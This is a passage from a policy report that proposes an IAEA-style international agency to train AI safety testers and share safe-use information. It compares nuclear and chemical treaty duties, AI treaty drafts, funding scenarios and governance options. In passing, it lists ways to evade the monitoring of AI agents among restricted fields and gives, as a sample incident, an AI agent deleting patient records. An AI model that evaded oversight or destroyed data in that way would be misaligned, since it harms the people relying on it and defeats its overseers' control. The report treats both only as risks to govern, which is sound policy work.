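When inspectors find that a recipient has broken the terms, the Board must call on it to correct the breach and must report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the recipient still doesn't comply, the Board can cut off the help and ask for the equipment back. The General Conference, in which every member has a seat, can suspend a state that has "persistently violated" the Statute. Members can also take disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice. These remedies work better for reactors than they would for training, because the AI agency could take back a server but not what a fellow had learned. It would therefore need to settle its conditions before the fellow travelled.

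### What a recipient signs

Two documents set out the detailed terms of the IAEA's nuclear assistance. The *Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (1979) apply to all its technical assistance, whoever pays for it. Each recipient's supplementary agreement follows the template in the *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance* and incorporates the UN Development Programme's standard agreement with the countries it helps, which provides most of the protection for visiting staff.

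| Subject | What a nuclear recipient promises | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Peaceful purposes only | No use of restricted tests to build weapons or attack networks |
| Safety | To apply the IAEA's standards to work that uses its help | To apply agreed test methods to systems the agency helped to examine |
| Security | To protect the facilities, equipment and materials involved | To keep restricted tests on approved computers |
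| Equipment | To maintain it and let visiting experts use it | The same for servers and paid access to models |
| Visiting staff | Immunity for official acts, prompt visas | The same |
| Passing help on to others | No express rule | Free for ordinary course material, agency's consent for restricted tests |
| Disputes with the organisation | Three arbitrators, whose decision is final | The same |

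The safety promise covers the standards "as they may be revised from time to time", so a government that signs it also accepts future rules it has not seen. This is a modest risk with radiation standards, which change slowly. AI test methods may change several times a year, and a small ministry could breach the promise by missing an update. The AI version of the promise could give members six months to adopt each revision.

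By 28 November 2024, when Grenada signed, 146 states had concluded these agreements (IAEA 2024). China is on the IAEA's list, but the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and Japan are not. The agreement is for countries that receive help, so countries that mainly provide it have no reason to sign. As a result, Ghana has promised prompt visas to the experts who come to teach its physicists, but the United States has made no matching promise under this agreement to Ghanaian physicists who want to train in Boston. The G-77's complaints about visas for trainees therefore concern something the hosts never agreed to provide. An AI treaty could require every member to sign, with one set of duties for receiving help and another for hosting.

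The lack of a rule on passing help to others does no harm for most training. Ghana and Morocco became teachers of nuclear medicine by passing on what they had learned. A strict ban would have stopped them, and it would stop an AI safety expert in Accra from training colleagues in Togo. Restricted tests do need a rule. Intelligence services often share material on the condition that the recipient gets the originator's permission before showing it to anyone else. The agency could put the same condition on its few dangerous tests and let members share everything else freely.

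The IAEA does very little to check the peaceful-use promise when it provides training. Under an annex to the 1979 rules, safeguards apply only to assistance in four sensitive fields: uranium enrichment, reprocessing spent fuel, making heavy water and handling plutonium. Even then, the help must make a "substantial contribution" to the project. Training courses, conferences and the nuclear literature database are exempt, as is information available in journals. Fellowships are normally exempt too, but IAEA staff must bring a case to the Board if they think a fellowship would contribute substantially to a sensitive project. The annex states that there are no precise criteria for this and leaves it to their judgement.

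An AI agency could use the same method with a different list of sensitive fields, which might include tests for biological weapons, tests for cyber attack, and ways to evade the monitoring of AI agents. A course on reading a developer's safety report would go ahead without review, while the agency's governing board would review a fellowship in a laboratory that tests whether models can help with pathogens. The exemption for courses would need to be narrower, however, because a participant could take home a complete test on a laptop.

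### Promises to "facilitate"

The best-known duty to share nuclear technology comes from Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). All parties "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and have the right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful applications, especially in states without nuclear weapons. The article also protects every party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, as long as the party keeps its promises about weapons.

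Governments have argued about Article IV of the NPT for half a century. In 1974 India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on limits and conditions for nuclear exports. Many developing countries see the group as a cartel that breaks Article IV. Iran has long maintained that the article protects its right to enrich uranium, while the United States has denied that the treaty gives any country a right to enrichment.

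Exporters have the better argument when the dispute is over specific items. A duty to facilitate exchange doesn't require them to supply everything a country requests, and the "fullest possible" exchange must still comply with the treaty's ban on helping others get nuclear weapons. A supplier that refused all exchange with a country in good standing would be much harder to defend. Most real disputes fall between these two cases, and the treaty names no court to decide them, so the same complaints recur at its review conferences. An AI treaty with this wording could expect similar complaints. A country that was refused a cyber-attack test would cite the duty to allow the fullest possible exchange, and the country that refused would reply that it had already shared as much as possible.

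The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the phrase twice. Article X applies it to means of protection against chemical weapons, such as masks and detectors, and Article XI applies it to peaceful chemistry. Article XI also bars members from keeping trade restrictions incompatible with their obligations. Article XI has led to the same dispute as the NPT, this time over the Australia Group, through which exporting countries have coordinated their controls on chemicals since 1985.

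Article X also sets specific duties that are a more useful model for an AI agency. Every member must choose at least one of three ways to help others defend themselves: paying into a voluntary fund, agreeing with the treaty's organisation to supply help on demand, or declaring within 180 days of joining what kind of help it could send. Members must also report every year on their own protective programmes. The organisation still has to urge some members to send these reports, but it can tell which reports are missing, whereas nobody could list the members that had failed in their duty to facilitate.

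The Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in September 2024, is the existing treaty closest in subject, though it concerns human rights and democracy rather than dangerous capabilities. Under Article 25, its parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI's effects in those areas. This duty is binding, but with three qualifications. Article 20 comes closer to training, because it obliges parties to encourage digital skills, including "specific expert skills" for the people who identify and reduce AI risks. That duty applies only to training at home, so a party could meet it with a grant to one university and would owe nothing to a neighbour with no university course to support.

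### What the AI treaty drafts contain

The drafts written specifically to control dangerous AI are much stricter than the Council of Europe convention about what states must stop, but none of the four proposals below requires states to train anyone.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would ban AI systems built with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that dozens of models had passed by mid-2025. It would also impose strong duties to share information. States and developers would have to report "insights about dangerous capabilities" and evidence of dangerous AI development, with developers using a channel that each state sets up. But the treaty sets no deadline or format for these reports. A separate article commits states to share information "in good faith" about how they monitor AI. The treaty mentions the Security Council as the recipient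 for reports of suspected dangerous systems, and a hotline between leaders. States promise only to negotiate about creating an international agency that might process everything else.

These duties would also miss most safe-use information. No state would have to report that a chatbot gives wrong drug doses in Twi, for example, because that is not a threat to global security. The lack of expert training also makes the draft's own duties harder to meet. Each state must prepare and regularly test a plan for detecting and halting a dangerous training run, but a government without people who can recognise one could sign the treaty and be unable to comply.

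The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published two versions of a treaty that differ on members' obligations. Article III of the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives members "the option of making voluntary contributions" for safety research and capacity-building. The money could pay for test facilities, information sharing and joint activities, loosely modelled on the IAEA's network of Nuclear Security Support Centres. Dues would pay for the regular budget, including inspectors, but training would depend on these contributions, which no member would be obliged to make.

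The other version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has no clause on capacity-building, but its Article VIII could restrict the training of experts. That article forbids members to assist or share banned research, and it counts "teaching", "hosting" and "publishing" as assistance. The restrictions cover new methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, so a course in existing test techniques should be lawful. But a fellow who discovered a much better way to retrain a model might have to report it through a secure channel and not tell the rest of her class. An agency that taught evaluators under this treaty would need someone to decide in advance whether its syllabus was allowed.

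MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement shows the same caution about test results. The treaty's technical body could share summaries of its own tests of new models, but the details would stay secret unless its head judged that releasing them would reduce the risk of human extinction. However, MIRI's suggested path to the agreement begins with limited transparency and information sharing between the United States and China, followed by secure channels between their officials. An agency with only the two IAEA powers could operate during those early stages, before either country had accepted any limit on training AI.

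*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between a general treaty and later protocols that members can join separately. The first of nine possible protocols covers access to safe AI tools, "capacity, skills, etc.", but the paper proposes negotiating the one on public safety early because it covers the most severe risks. It suggests that under the safety protocol, states "shall" enforce international standards at home and "shall fully cooperate" with verification. A state could join the convention and the safety protocol even if the skills protocol never came into being.

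Their proposed agency would also license and audit AI developers directly in countries with no competent body of their own. This may be sensible for a country with one developer, since a visiting auditor costs less than a permanent team. But the country would still have nobody to test the hundreds of foreign systems that its hospitals and ministries buy.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023 and proposes a treaty of its own. Under this treaty, AI safety institutes would audit every model above a certain size, and states would have to pause development if the institutes found an unacceptable risk. As groundwork for the treaty, but not as one of its clauses, the paper recommends requiring companies to report incidents and allowing citizens to do so. It also mentions other researchers' suggestion that regional institutes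 could support countries that have no institute, but doesn't include this in its list of treaty provisions.

The drafters might argue that only a few countries need people who can audit advanced AI, because only a few build it. That is reasonable for the MIRI agreement, in which American and Chinese inspectors do most of the checking. It is less convincing for the treaty by Scholefield and colleagues, which relies on a network of institutes that most members would not have. If the network consisted of eight or nine rich countries, the other members would have to accept its decisions without being able to examine the reasons.

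Scholefield and colleagues also cite a study by Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. A treaty on training and information doesn't deal with trade or finance, and it has no built-in enforcement mechanism. It can withhold help from members that break its rules, but this puts little pressure on members that don't need help.

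### When companies hold the knowledge

A treaty would not directly bind company researchers, who far outnumber government testers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, after counting 2,708 names in the contributor lists of six models. Britain's AI Security Institute has just over 2% of that number. When a state promises to share what is known about a model's faults, that information often belongs to a company.

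A member state would have to pass laws to meet its obligations. The Chemical Weapons Convention explicitly requires such laws. Each member must forbid its citizens and companies to do what the treaty forbids the state to do, and must set up a national authority to deal with the treaty's organisation. The United States passed an implementing act in 1998, which gave the government legal power over private chemical plants. The Council of Europe's AI convention is looser and lets each country decide how to apply it to the private sector, as Cass-Beggs and colleagues note.

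A member state would first need a law on incident reporting. California and the European Union already require developers to report serious incidents, but a law that sends reports to a national office does not automatically let that office share them abroad. In federal countries, a state government may hold the reports. If the United States joined, the federal government would have to provide the agency with reports held by California's Office of Emergency Services. International law does not accept a country's internal arrangements as an excuse for failing to meet its obligations, so the federal government would need its own reporting law or an agreement with California before joining. Countries without developers also need reporting laws, because their hospitals and tax offices will see many of the failures first.

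Companies that refuse to share information usually cite trade secrets. They have a legitimate interest in keeping a training method from their competitors, but they can also use the label to hide an embarrassing fault. A 1984 US Supreme Court case shows how a government can prepare for this. Monsanto had given the federal government data on its pesticides and objected when the law allowed the government to use and disclose it. The court held that a trade secret is property, so the government might owe compensation if it broke a promise of secrecy. It owed nothing for data that Monsanto submitted after the law had warned of possible disclosure. An AI reporting law should therefore state from the start which parts of a report will go to the agency and who will read them.

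The agency's staff would have to keep secrets too. The IAEA Statute forbids IAEA staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Members would need a similar rule for officials who receive restricted warnings, and an exception in any freedom of information law that would otherwise require a ministry to publish the warnings. Without these protections, a developer in San Francisco could reasonably hesitate to tell 60 foreign governments about a weakness it has not yet repaired.

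Export controls can block training even when everyone involved wants it. Under American rules on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreign visitor counts as exporting it, and the laboratory may need a licence first. Published material is outside these rules, so a course based on public tests would not need a licence, but a fellow's work on an unpublished cyber-attack test might. Applying for a licence for each fellow would be slow, and a cautious laboratory might reject foreign applicants to avoid it. Members could instead issue one general licence each year for a list of approved courses and placements.

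Governments are reluctant to give up control of visas, but they have given up some for security reasons. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges members to issue visas, valid for at least two years, to the inspectors on an approved list. In 1992 the United States set aside up to 750 immigration visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other advanced fields. The security case for admitting AI fellows is weaker, and few governments would promise to admit everyone another state nominates. They might accept an obligation to decide on each visa within 30 days and to explain any refusal.

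No treaty can make a company lend its engineers, and hardly any government would order it to, but governments are large customers and could ask for engineers' time in their contracts. A ministry that spends millions on an AI system could require the supplier to provide 20 days a year of an engineer's time for the agency's courses. Engineers often sign promises not to discuss their work, which may prevent them from teaching. The MIRI agreement would cancel such promises for people who report violations of the treaty. An engineer who teaches needs less than that, perhaps a letter from the employer listing the subjects she may discuss.

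### Model clauses, from weakest to strongest

The clauses below apply these precedents to the agency's two powers. They are listed from the least pressure on a member to the most, though governments would disagree about the exact order.

| Model clause | Kind of duty | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Members may offer the agency experts, fellowship places and safe-use information. | None | Nothing |
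| Each member should share the safe-use information that it judges helpful. | Not binding | Nothing, though the agency could publish a list of who shared |
| Members undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of experts and safe-use information. | Conduct | A pattern of obstruction, such as refusing every fellow without a reason |
| A member that refuses a fellow's visa or a request for information shall give written reasons within 30 days. | Result | A dated request and no letter |
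| Each member shall choose a contribution from the agency's list by 31 January and deliver it within the year. | Result | No declaration, or no delivery in the agency's records |
| A member that receives help or hosts a fellow shall give the agency the tests and course material that result, within 90 days. | Result | A project plan that promises a test, and no test |
| Each member shall require developers and large users of AI to report serious incidents, and shall let its authorities pass the reports to the agency. | Result for passing the law, conduct for enforcing it | No such law, or a law with no reports and no penalties |
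| Each member shall warn the agency within 24 hours of learning of an AI fault that could seriously harm people in other member states. | Result | Proof that an official knew earlier and kept silent |

The International Court of Justice has upheld a duty similar to the clause on giving reasons. Djibouti complained to the court that France had refused to hand over a judge's file. Their treaty let France refuse if it considered that handing over the file would harm its essential interests. In 2008 the court accepted the refusal but found that France had broken the treaty by not properly explaining it. Members of an AI agency will insist on a national security exception and will want to decide for themselves when it applies. A duty to give reasons at least puts each use of the exception on record.

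The duty to choose a contribution, modelled on Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, would probably do the most for training. The agency's list could include hosting nine fellows a year, lending an expert for 60 days, running a course, or translating teaching material into a language that no other member covers. Barbados could choose translation, and Britain could host fellows. Ten members hosting nine fellows a year each, two or three at a time, would fill the 90 places a year in the five-year training plan. Members might all choose translation, but the agency could prevent this by limiting how many may pick each item.

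The duty to warn is the strictest in the table and the hardest to enforce. Other members would have to prove what an official knew and when, and the evidence would be in the files of the government they were accusing. Monitoring stations abroad would not detect a software fault, so proof would most likely come from an employee who spoke up or from a developer's record of when it told the government. A treaty with this clause therefore needs to protect whistleblowers, and members should require developers to keep copies of the warnings they send to ministries.

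The agency also needs a quick way to ask questions before anyone makes an accusation, because many late warnings will have an innocent explanation, such as an email sent to an official on leave. It could use the same timetable as the MIRI agreement, which gives a member 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to answer it.

If the treaty could include only a few duties, it would be best to start with the three that have dates and physical results: written reasons, yearly contributions and material produced with help. A junior employee could check all three in a week from the agency's own records. These duties would also produce some fellowships and tests even if no member ever admitted to an incident. The reporting law could follow within two or three years, since parliaments need time. The 24-hour warning could begin as a duty of conduct until members had practised it.

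Penalties should match what each member gets from the agency. Losing next year's places would matter a great deal to a country that receives fellowships, but a country that mostly hosts fellows would hardly notice. For a host country, the most the agency can do may be to list it publicly among the members that missed their contributions. No penalty should cut a member off from urgent warnings, because that would punish hospital patients for their government's conduct, and attackers could take over unprotected systems there and use them against other members.

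Some duties should also continue after a state leaves. A state that leaves the IAEA is still bound by the project agreements it has signed, including the promise not to use the help for military purposes. A state that left the AI agency would keep its trained experts and the restricted tests it had received, so it should have to agree, when it joins, to keep protecting those tests and not pass them on after leaving.

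## Who would pay, decide and be admitted

None of the model clauses covers the agency's own costs. International bodies mostly raise money from governments through assessed dues and voluntary payments. Under assessed dues, each member owes a fixed share, based mainly on the size of its economy, and any unpaid share remains a debt. Governments choose whether to make voluntary payments, though the body may set a yearly target and suggest how much each should give.

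The IAEA uses both dues and voluntary contributions. Under Article XIV of its Statute, dues cover staff, meetings, safeguards, the preparation of projects and the distribution of information. Charges to members and voluntary contributions must cover the equipment and services that go into projects. If an AI treaty had the same article, dues would cover incident warnings, but fellowships would probably depend on voluntary contributions.

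### The Technical Cooperation Fund

The IAEA pays for most of its training through the Technical Cooperation Fund, to which members contribute voluntarily. The target for contributions in 2024 was €96 million, and members paid 95.0 per cent of it. Of the 177 members, 111 paid their suggested share in full, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing, according to the IAEA.

The 50 members' shares added up to only about €3.7 million, under 4 per cent of the target, and more than half of that was Spain's. The United States and China each paid 98.6 per cent of their shares, and Cameroon gave more than five times its share of €11,520. The IAEA did not cut off members that gave nothing. Ethiopia, for example, did not legally owe the €9,600 it left unpaid, and the fund spent about €740,000 on help to Ethiopia that year.

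The programme also had three smaller sources of support:

| Source, 2024 | Amount | Who chooses what it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Members' payments to the fund | €91.2 million | The Board, when it approves the programme |
| Extra donor money | €34.1 million | Largely the donor |
| Recipients' own share of project costs | €3.9 million | The Board |
| Experts' time and course costs, given free | €0.3 million | The government that offers them |

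The IAEA billed recipients €4.3 million for 2024, so most of them paid, although some of the €3.9 million settled older debts.

The United States gave €15.4 million of the extra donor money and Japan gave €9.3 million, together nearly three quarters of the total. Such money is hard to plan around because the amount varies widely from year to year. It was €12.3 million in 2019, €44.1 million in 2020 and €23.5 million in 2021, while members' payments to the fund stayed between €80 million and €86 million.

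It also gives donors a second chance to choose which projects go ahead. The fund's target for 2026 is €98 million, and the IAEA's planners assume that members will pay 94 per cent of it. But the 2026–2027 programme contains unfunded activities worth €69.3 million in 2026 and €57.1 million in 2027, according to the G-77 and China. These wait until a donor picks them. A government that could not get a project removed from the list can leave it unfunded without a vote. In an AI agency, tests for cyber attack would soon find a sponsor, while a test of medical advice in Twi might wait for years.

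Companies could give money too. The nuclear programme already accepts small sums from firms and foundations, such as €100,000 from a Japanese foundation in 2024. A leading AI developer could easily afford the five-year training plan's full cost of $19.5 million a year, but it would then be paying the people who judge its products. The agency could accept company money only for its common fund, publish every payment and limit the total to perhaps a tenth of its income.

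### Are dues safer?

Dues are reliable on paper, because members owe them, but the IAEA's recent experience is less reassuring. By the end of October 2025, its voluntary fund had received €70.6 million, or 72.1 per cent of its target, and members were about €135 million behind with their dues, according to AllMind's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*. The fund had reached 99.6 per cent of its target by 31 December, as the G-77 and China noted the following June, so nearly all of its shortfall was due to late payment.

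Payment of dues did not recover. The 2025 accounts showed €124.2 million outstanding, nearly a third of the dues assessed for that year, which the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* calls unprecedented. In June 2026 the Director General warned that the IAEA could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

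The penalty for not paying is weak, because a member loses its vote only when its arrears reach two years of dues. A government can therefore always pay late and keep voting. Pearls and Irritations' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the budget at 45 per cent and describes their delays as bullying. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a late payment is pressure or a slow budget process, but the secretariat has to cut its plans either way.

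The chemical weapons body had the same trouble in November 2026. It was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, mostly because the United States had not paid in full, and its new head said it would pause operations in December to assess its situation. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that work to destroy banned munitions in Syria might have to stop temporarily.

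Another drawback of dues is that big payers resist any increase. From the 1980s, a group of mainly Western governments held UN bodies to budgets that grew no faster than inflation, and later to no growth at all in cash terms. At 3 per cent inflation, a frozen budget loses about a quarter of its value in ten years.

Dues could sensibly fund the small permanent staff, with voluntary contributions covering the rest. The 15 staff in the training plan and seven people to check incident reports would cost about $4.4 million a year at $200,000 each. If dues followed the IAEA fund's scale, Ghana would owe about $1,000 of that and Barbados about $350. A parliament could approve those sums without a debate, and the warnings would continue even in a year when donors lost interest in fellowships.

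### A €50 million fund, with and without Washington

Suppose the agency set up a voluntary fund of €50 million a year, using the contribution scale of the IAEA's 2024 fund. The last two columns show what happens if the United States stays out.

| Member | Share | Everyone pays | US pays nothing | Others fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | €12.5 million | 0 | 0 |
| China | 14.675% | €7.3 million | €7.3 million | €9.8 million |
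| Japan | 7.728% | €3.9 million | €3.9 million | €5.2 million |
| Germany | 5.879% | €2.9 million | €2.9 million | €3.9 million |
| Ghana | 0.023% | €11,500 | €11,500 | €15,300 |
| Barbados | 0.008% | €4,000 | €4,000 | €5,300 |
| All others | 46.687% | €23.3 million | €23.3 million | €31.1 million |
| Total | 100% | €50 million | €37.5 million | €50 million |

Every other member would have to pay a third more to fill the gap. That would add €1,300 to Barbados's contribution and about €1 million each to Japan's and Germany's. China would become the largest contributor, paying almost 20 per cent of the total. Some governments would probably prefer a smaller agency to one in which China pays the most.

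The real total would also be lower, because some members would not pay. Members other than the United States paid about 94 per cent of their shares of the IAEA's fund in 2024. At that rate the agency would collect roughly €35 million, or about €28 million if China stayed out as well.

Even €28 million would more than cover the five-year training plan. President Trump has rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so the column without American money may be the realistic one. The agency could survive without that money, but it could not buy access to the American laboratories and models that its fellows would want to use in their training.

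Losing the money suddenly would be worse than never having had it. If the agency promised €50 million worth of courses and placements in January and learned in June that €12.5 million was not coming, it would have to cut a quarter of the year's work from the remaining six months. Late payment would do similar but briefer damage. If members paid as slowly as they paid the IAEA's fund in 2025, the agency would have only €36 million at the end of October. It would need either a reserve of about €14 million to cover the gap or a rule that it commits money only after receiving it. The rule is safer for a new body, but it would delay the first fellowships by up to a year.

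### Who could stop a training project

The IAEA has the same three organs as most treaty bodies. The General Conference, where each member has one vote, meets every year to approve the budget, admit states and confirm the choice of Director General. The Board of Governors makes most decisions between those meetings, and the secretariat carries out the work. Article III of MIRI's 2025 draft treaty gives its proposed International Superintelligence Agency the same three parts, but with a council much smaller than the IAEA's board.

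| | IAEA Board | Council in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 35 | 15 |
| Reserved | 13, for states advanced in nuclear technology | 5, for the permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Elected | 22, by region | 10, by region |
| Most decisions | Simple majority | Simple majority |
| Two-thirds majority | The size of the budget | Appointing or recalling the Director-General |
| Votes that defeat an ordinary proposal if everyone votes | 18 | 8 |

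No state has a veto in either body. The draft gives the five permanent members of the Security Council seats but none of the special powers they have there. If all five walked out, the ten elected members could still hold a meeting, but only if all ten were present.

The IAEA's Board approves the whole two-year programme together, and few governments would vote down 452 projects to stop one training project they dislike. Members also prefer to agree without a vote. The G-77 and China, for example, "joins the consensus" when the committee sends the programme to the Board. A government that objects to a project can raise the matter early and bargain, as the United States and others did over Iran's reactor.

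The MIRI draft does not make its council responsible for approving training projects. Eight of its 15 members could still stop a project indirectly, through the council's powers over policy, its budget recommendations and its oversight of the secretariat. A donor could do so more easily, because the draft relies on voluntary contributions for capacity-building. One government could end a course by withdrawing its money, even if the whole council supported the course.

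The draft's reserved seats would suit a training agency badly. Russia would have a permanent seat however little advanced AI it built, while South Korea, which makes much of the memory that AI chips need, would have to win an election. The IAEA's rule of reserving seats for the most technically advanced members is more logical, but governments would argue at length about how to rank countries in AI. Hosting is easier to measure, and the agency would depend on it. The agency could reserve five of 15 seats for the members that had hosted the most fellows in the past three years, and let the regions elect the other ten. Morocco could then earn a reserved seat by hosting fellows, though it would not qualify for one under any ranking of AI companies.

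The council would need to review only the placements that involve restricted tests. Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General can change certain technical limits immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. An AI agency could use the same rule to send an expert team to a hospital in urgent cases, and the team would leave after 30 days unless the agency's council approved a longer stay.

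An assembly of all members can fail to agree on even its routine resolutions. The IAEA's General Conference of September 2026 agreed none of its five customary resolutions, including the one on technical cooperation, according to the Russian mission quoted in RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026). The Statute would have allowed a vote. Training continued because the Board had already approved the programme and older resolutions still guided the secretariat. An AI treaty should similarly keep last year's budget and instructions in force until members agree on new ones.

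### Open to all, or only to states that accept limits?

Joining the IAEA is fairly easy. The Board recommends an applicant and the Conference approves it, after both have judged the state "able and willing" to meet the obligations of membership. A member does not have to give up nuclear weapons or join the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel belong to the IAEA but never joined that treaty.

Even non-members can get help: the 2026–2027 programme includes work with Palestine, which has observer status. Taiwan would be a harder case for an AI agency. It makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and has many skilled engineers, but China would almost certainly oppose its membership. The World Trade Organization admitted Taiwan as a "separate customs territory", and an AI agency might admit it on similar terms, or at least invite Taiwanese testers as individuals.

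The alternative is a club like the one in the MIRI draft, where member states accept limits on AI development and checks on their compliance, and only members vote or share the benefits. An agency could attach the same condition to training and information alone, so that a government would receive fellowships only after opening its data centres to inspectors.

Supporters of conditions can argue from fairness, since states that accept limits give something up and might resent others receiving the same help without doing so. They can also cite the American audits of nuclear help to sanctioned states.

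However, withholding this help would put little pressure on any government, because the five-year plan costs only about $325,000 a year for each of its 60 states. No government would give up its best models for that amount, and most have no such models to limit. The condition would mostly hurt countries such as Ghana, whose hospitals would lose their testers, and it would not make dangerous projects abroad any less likely. It could even weaken the limits, because the excluded countries would have nobody able to recognise a dangerous project that moved there.

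The case for universal membership is mainly practical. The same faulty AI agent may be running in hospitals in 100 countries, and the agency would learn about faults only from places where someone can report them. Open access also has broad political support in the nuclear field. The EU, whose members and Commission gave more than €26 million in 2025, supports the "demand-driven and non-discriminatory" character of the IAEA's programme.

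The G-77 and China go further and call any condition on help inconsistent with the Statute, but the text is not that strict. It forbids political, economic, military or other conditions "incompatible with the provisions of this Statute", and it requires recipients to promise peaceful use, so some conditions are plainly allowed. They attach to the help rather than to membership. An AI agency could work in the same way:

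| Status | What the state receives | What it must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member | Public guidance and the safe part of urgent warnings | Nothing |
| Observer | Also open courses and members' incident reports | Confidentiality |
| Member | Also fellowships, expert visits and a vote | Dues, a yearly contribution, written reasons for refusals |
| Member cleared for restricted help | Also the most dangerous tests | Approved computers, no passing on, visits to check both |

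A state could then join within months and apply for clearance later or not at all. The visits in the last row would involve checking one locked room and its records. This is a much smaller request than access to a country's data centres, and most governments would find it easy to grant.

Suspension should be rare and difficult. The IAEA's Conference can suspend a persistent violator by a two-thirds vote, but only if the Board recommends it. If about 180 members vote, 120 must be in favour. This threshold protects unpopular members from a temporary majority. In September 2026, Iran called for the suspension of the United States, RIA Novosti reported, but had little chance of success. The Director-General should, however, be able to act alone to withdraw clearance for restricted tests, subject to the council's review, because leaks must be dealt with within days.

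### Should the trainers also be the police?

The IAEA promotes nuclear technology and polices it, and its members disagree about which job comes first. The G-77 and China call the promotion and transfer of technology to developing countries the "main statutory function" and complain that funding for it has not kept up with the number of countries helped. They also hold that nuclear safety "should not hamper the promotion" of the technology. Critics of a combined body fear this view because an organisation that promotes reactors has a reason to be lenient about their faults.

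The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress broke it up in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate commission, largely because critics thought the promoters had too much influence over the regulators.

An AI training agency would have a milder version of this conflict. It would teach people to judge AI and would not need AI sales to grow, but it would depend on favours from organisations it might have to criticise. If a developer lent models to 40 fellows a year, the agency's staff would hesitate to tell every member about a fault in one of those models. Inspection duties would make this worse, because the developer could threaten to end the loans whenever an inspector asked an unwelcome question.

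Policing would also discourage information sharing. American pilots report their near misses to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, because the regulator can take away their licences. Similarly, if the agency could punish a health ministry, the ministry might send a shorter report, or none, after an AI agent deleted patient records.

These objections have good replies, the most important of which is political. Developing countries have enough votes in the IAEA's Conference to block its budget, which needs a two-thirds majority, and they accept spending on inspection partly because the same organisation sends them radiotherapy machines. An inspectorate that offered most members nothing would struggle to get their votes. A joint body could also have its scarce specialists both teach and inspect, whereas two separate agencies would compete to hire them. Someone who had spent a year teaching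 evaluators in Nairobi would be a better inspector for it.

No AI inspectorate exists at present, and there is no reason to burden a small training body with fears about powers that nobody has agreed to. Its treaty could bar any future inspectors, as well as the courts, from using voluntary incident reports against the people who filed them. If governments later created an inspectorate, the two bodies could share a conference, so that members could still trade votes on training for votes on inspection. They should have separate budgets, files and heads. Specialists could move between them, but should wait a year or so before inspecting a laboratory that had recently hosted their fellows.

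Above all, training and inspection need separate budgets. Legal commitments usually require inspection but not training, so a Director-General who controls both budgets will protect funding for inspection and postpone courses when money runs short.

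## Whether sharing knowledge lowers or raises the danger

Even a well-funded agency with sensible rules could do harm if the knowledge it spread helped more people build or misuse dangerous AI. Its supporters expect it to reduce the danger, because governments that understand AI should have fewer accidents and may have less reason to race each other. Researchers have modelled both possibilities mathematically, and the nuclear programme provides seventy years of experience to compare with the models.

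### A pact between a leader and a laggard

In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a country that leads in AI could persuade a rival to leave the race by sharing some of its discoveries. In their model, two countries work through the same sequence of discoveries. A later breakthrough, "transformative AI", gives a lasting advantage to the country that reaches it first, but neither country knows how far away it is.

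In every round of the game, each country first decides whether to pay for research. Chance then determines who makes a discovery and whether either country's research causes an accident that harms both. Finally, the leading country decides how many of its discoveries to share with the other.

Under the pact, the laggard gives up its pursuit of the breakthrough and only the leader does research. In return, the leader hands over one of its older discoveries whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between the two countries stays the same. No court enforces the pact, but if the leader withholds a discovery it owes or the laggard starts researching, both countries return to racing permanently. The pact therefore lasts only while each country expects to do better inside it than outside.

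In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a round of research reduces a country's payoff by 1 and has a 40 per cent chance of producing a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 a round to a country that has it alone, or 0.45 a round to each country if both have it. Each new discovery by the leading country has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough, which gives the winner 1 a round for ever and the loser −4 a round. Each country's research also causes accidents that reduce each country's payoff by an average of 0.25 a round. Payoffs lose 5 per cent of their value with each round of waiting, so 1 a round for ever, starting next round, is worth 19 now.

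Under the pact, the laggard has a 36 per cent chance each round of receiving a discovery that will be worth 8.55 to it over time, which adds 3.08 on average. It also has a 4 per cent chance of losing the contest for good, at a cost of 76, which subtracts 3.04. Accidents take another 0.25. The laggard therefore loses about 0.21 a round, or 2.4 over the expected life of the pact. Whether it accepts this depends on how it would do in a race:

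| Gap in discoveries | Laggard keeps the pact | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader withholds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 24.9 | The laggard races |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 | The pact holds |
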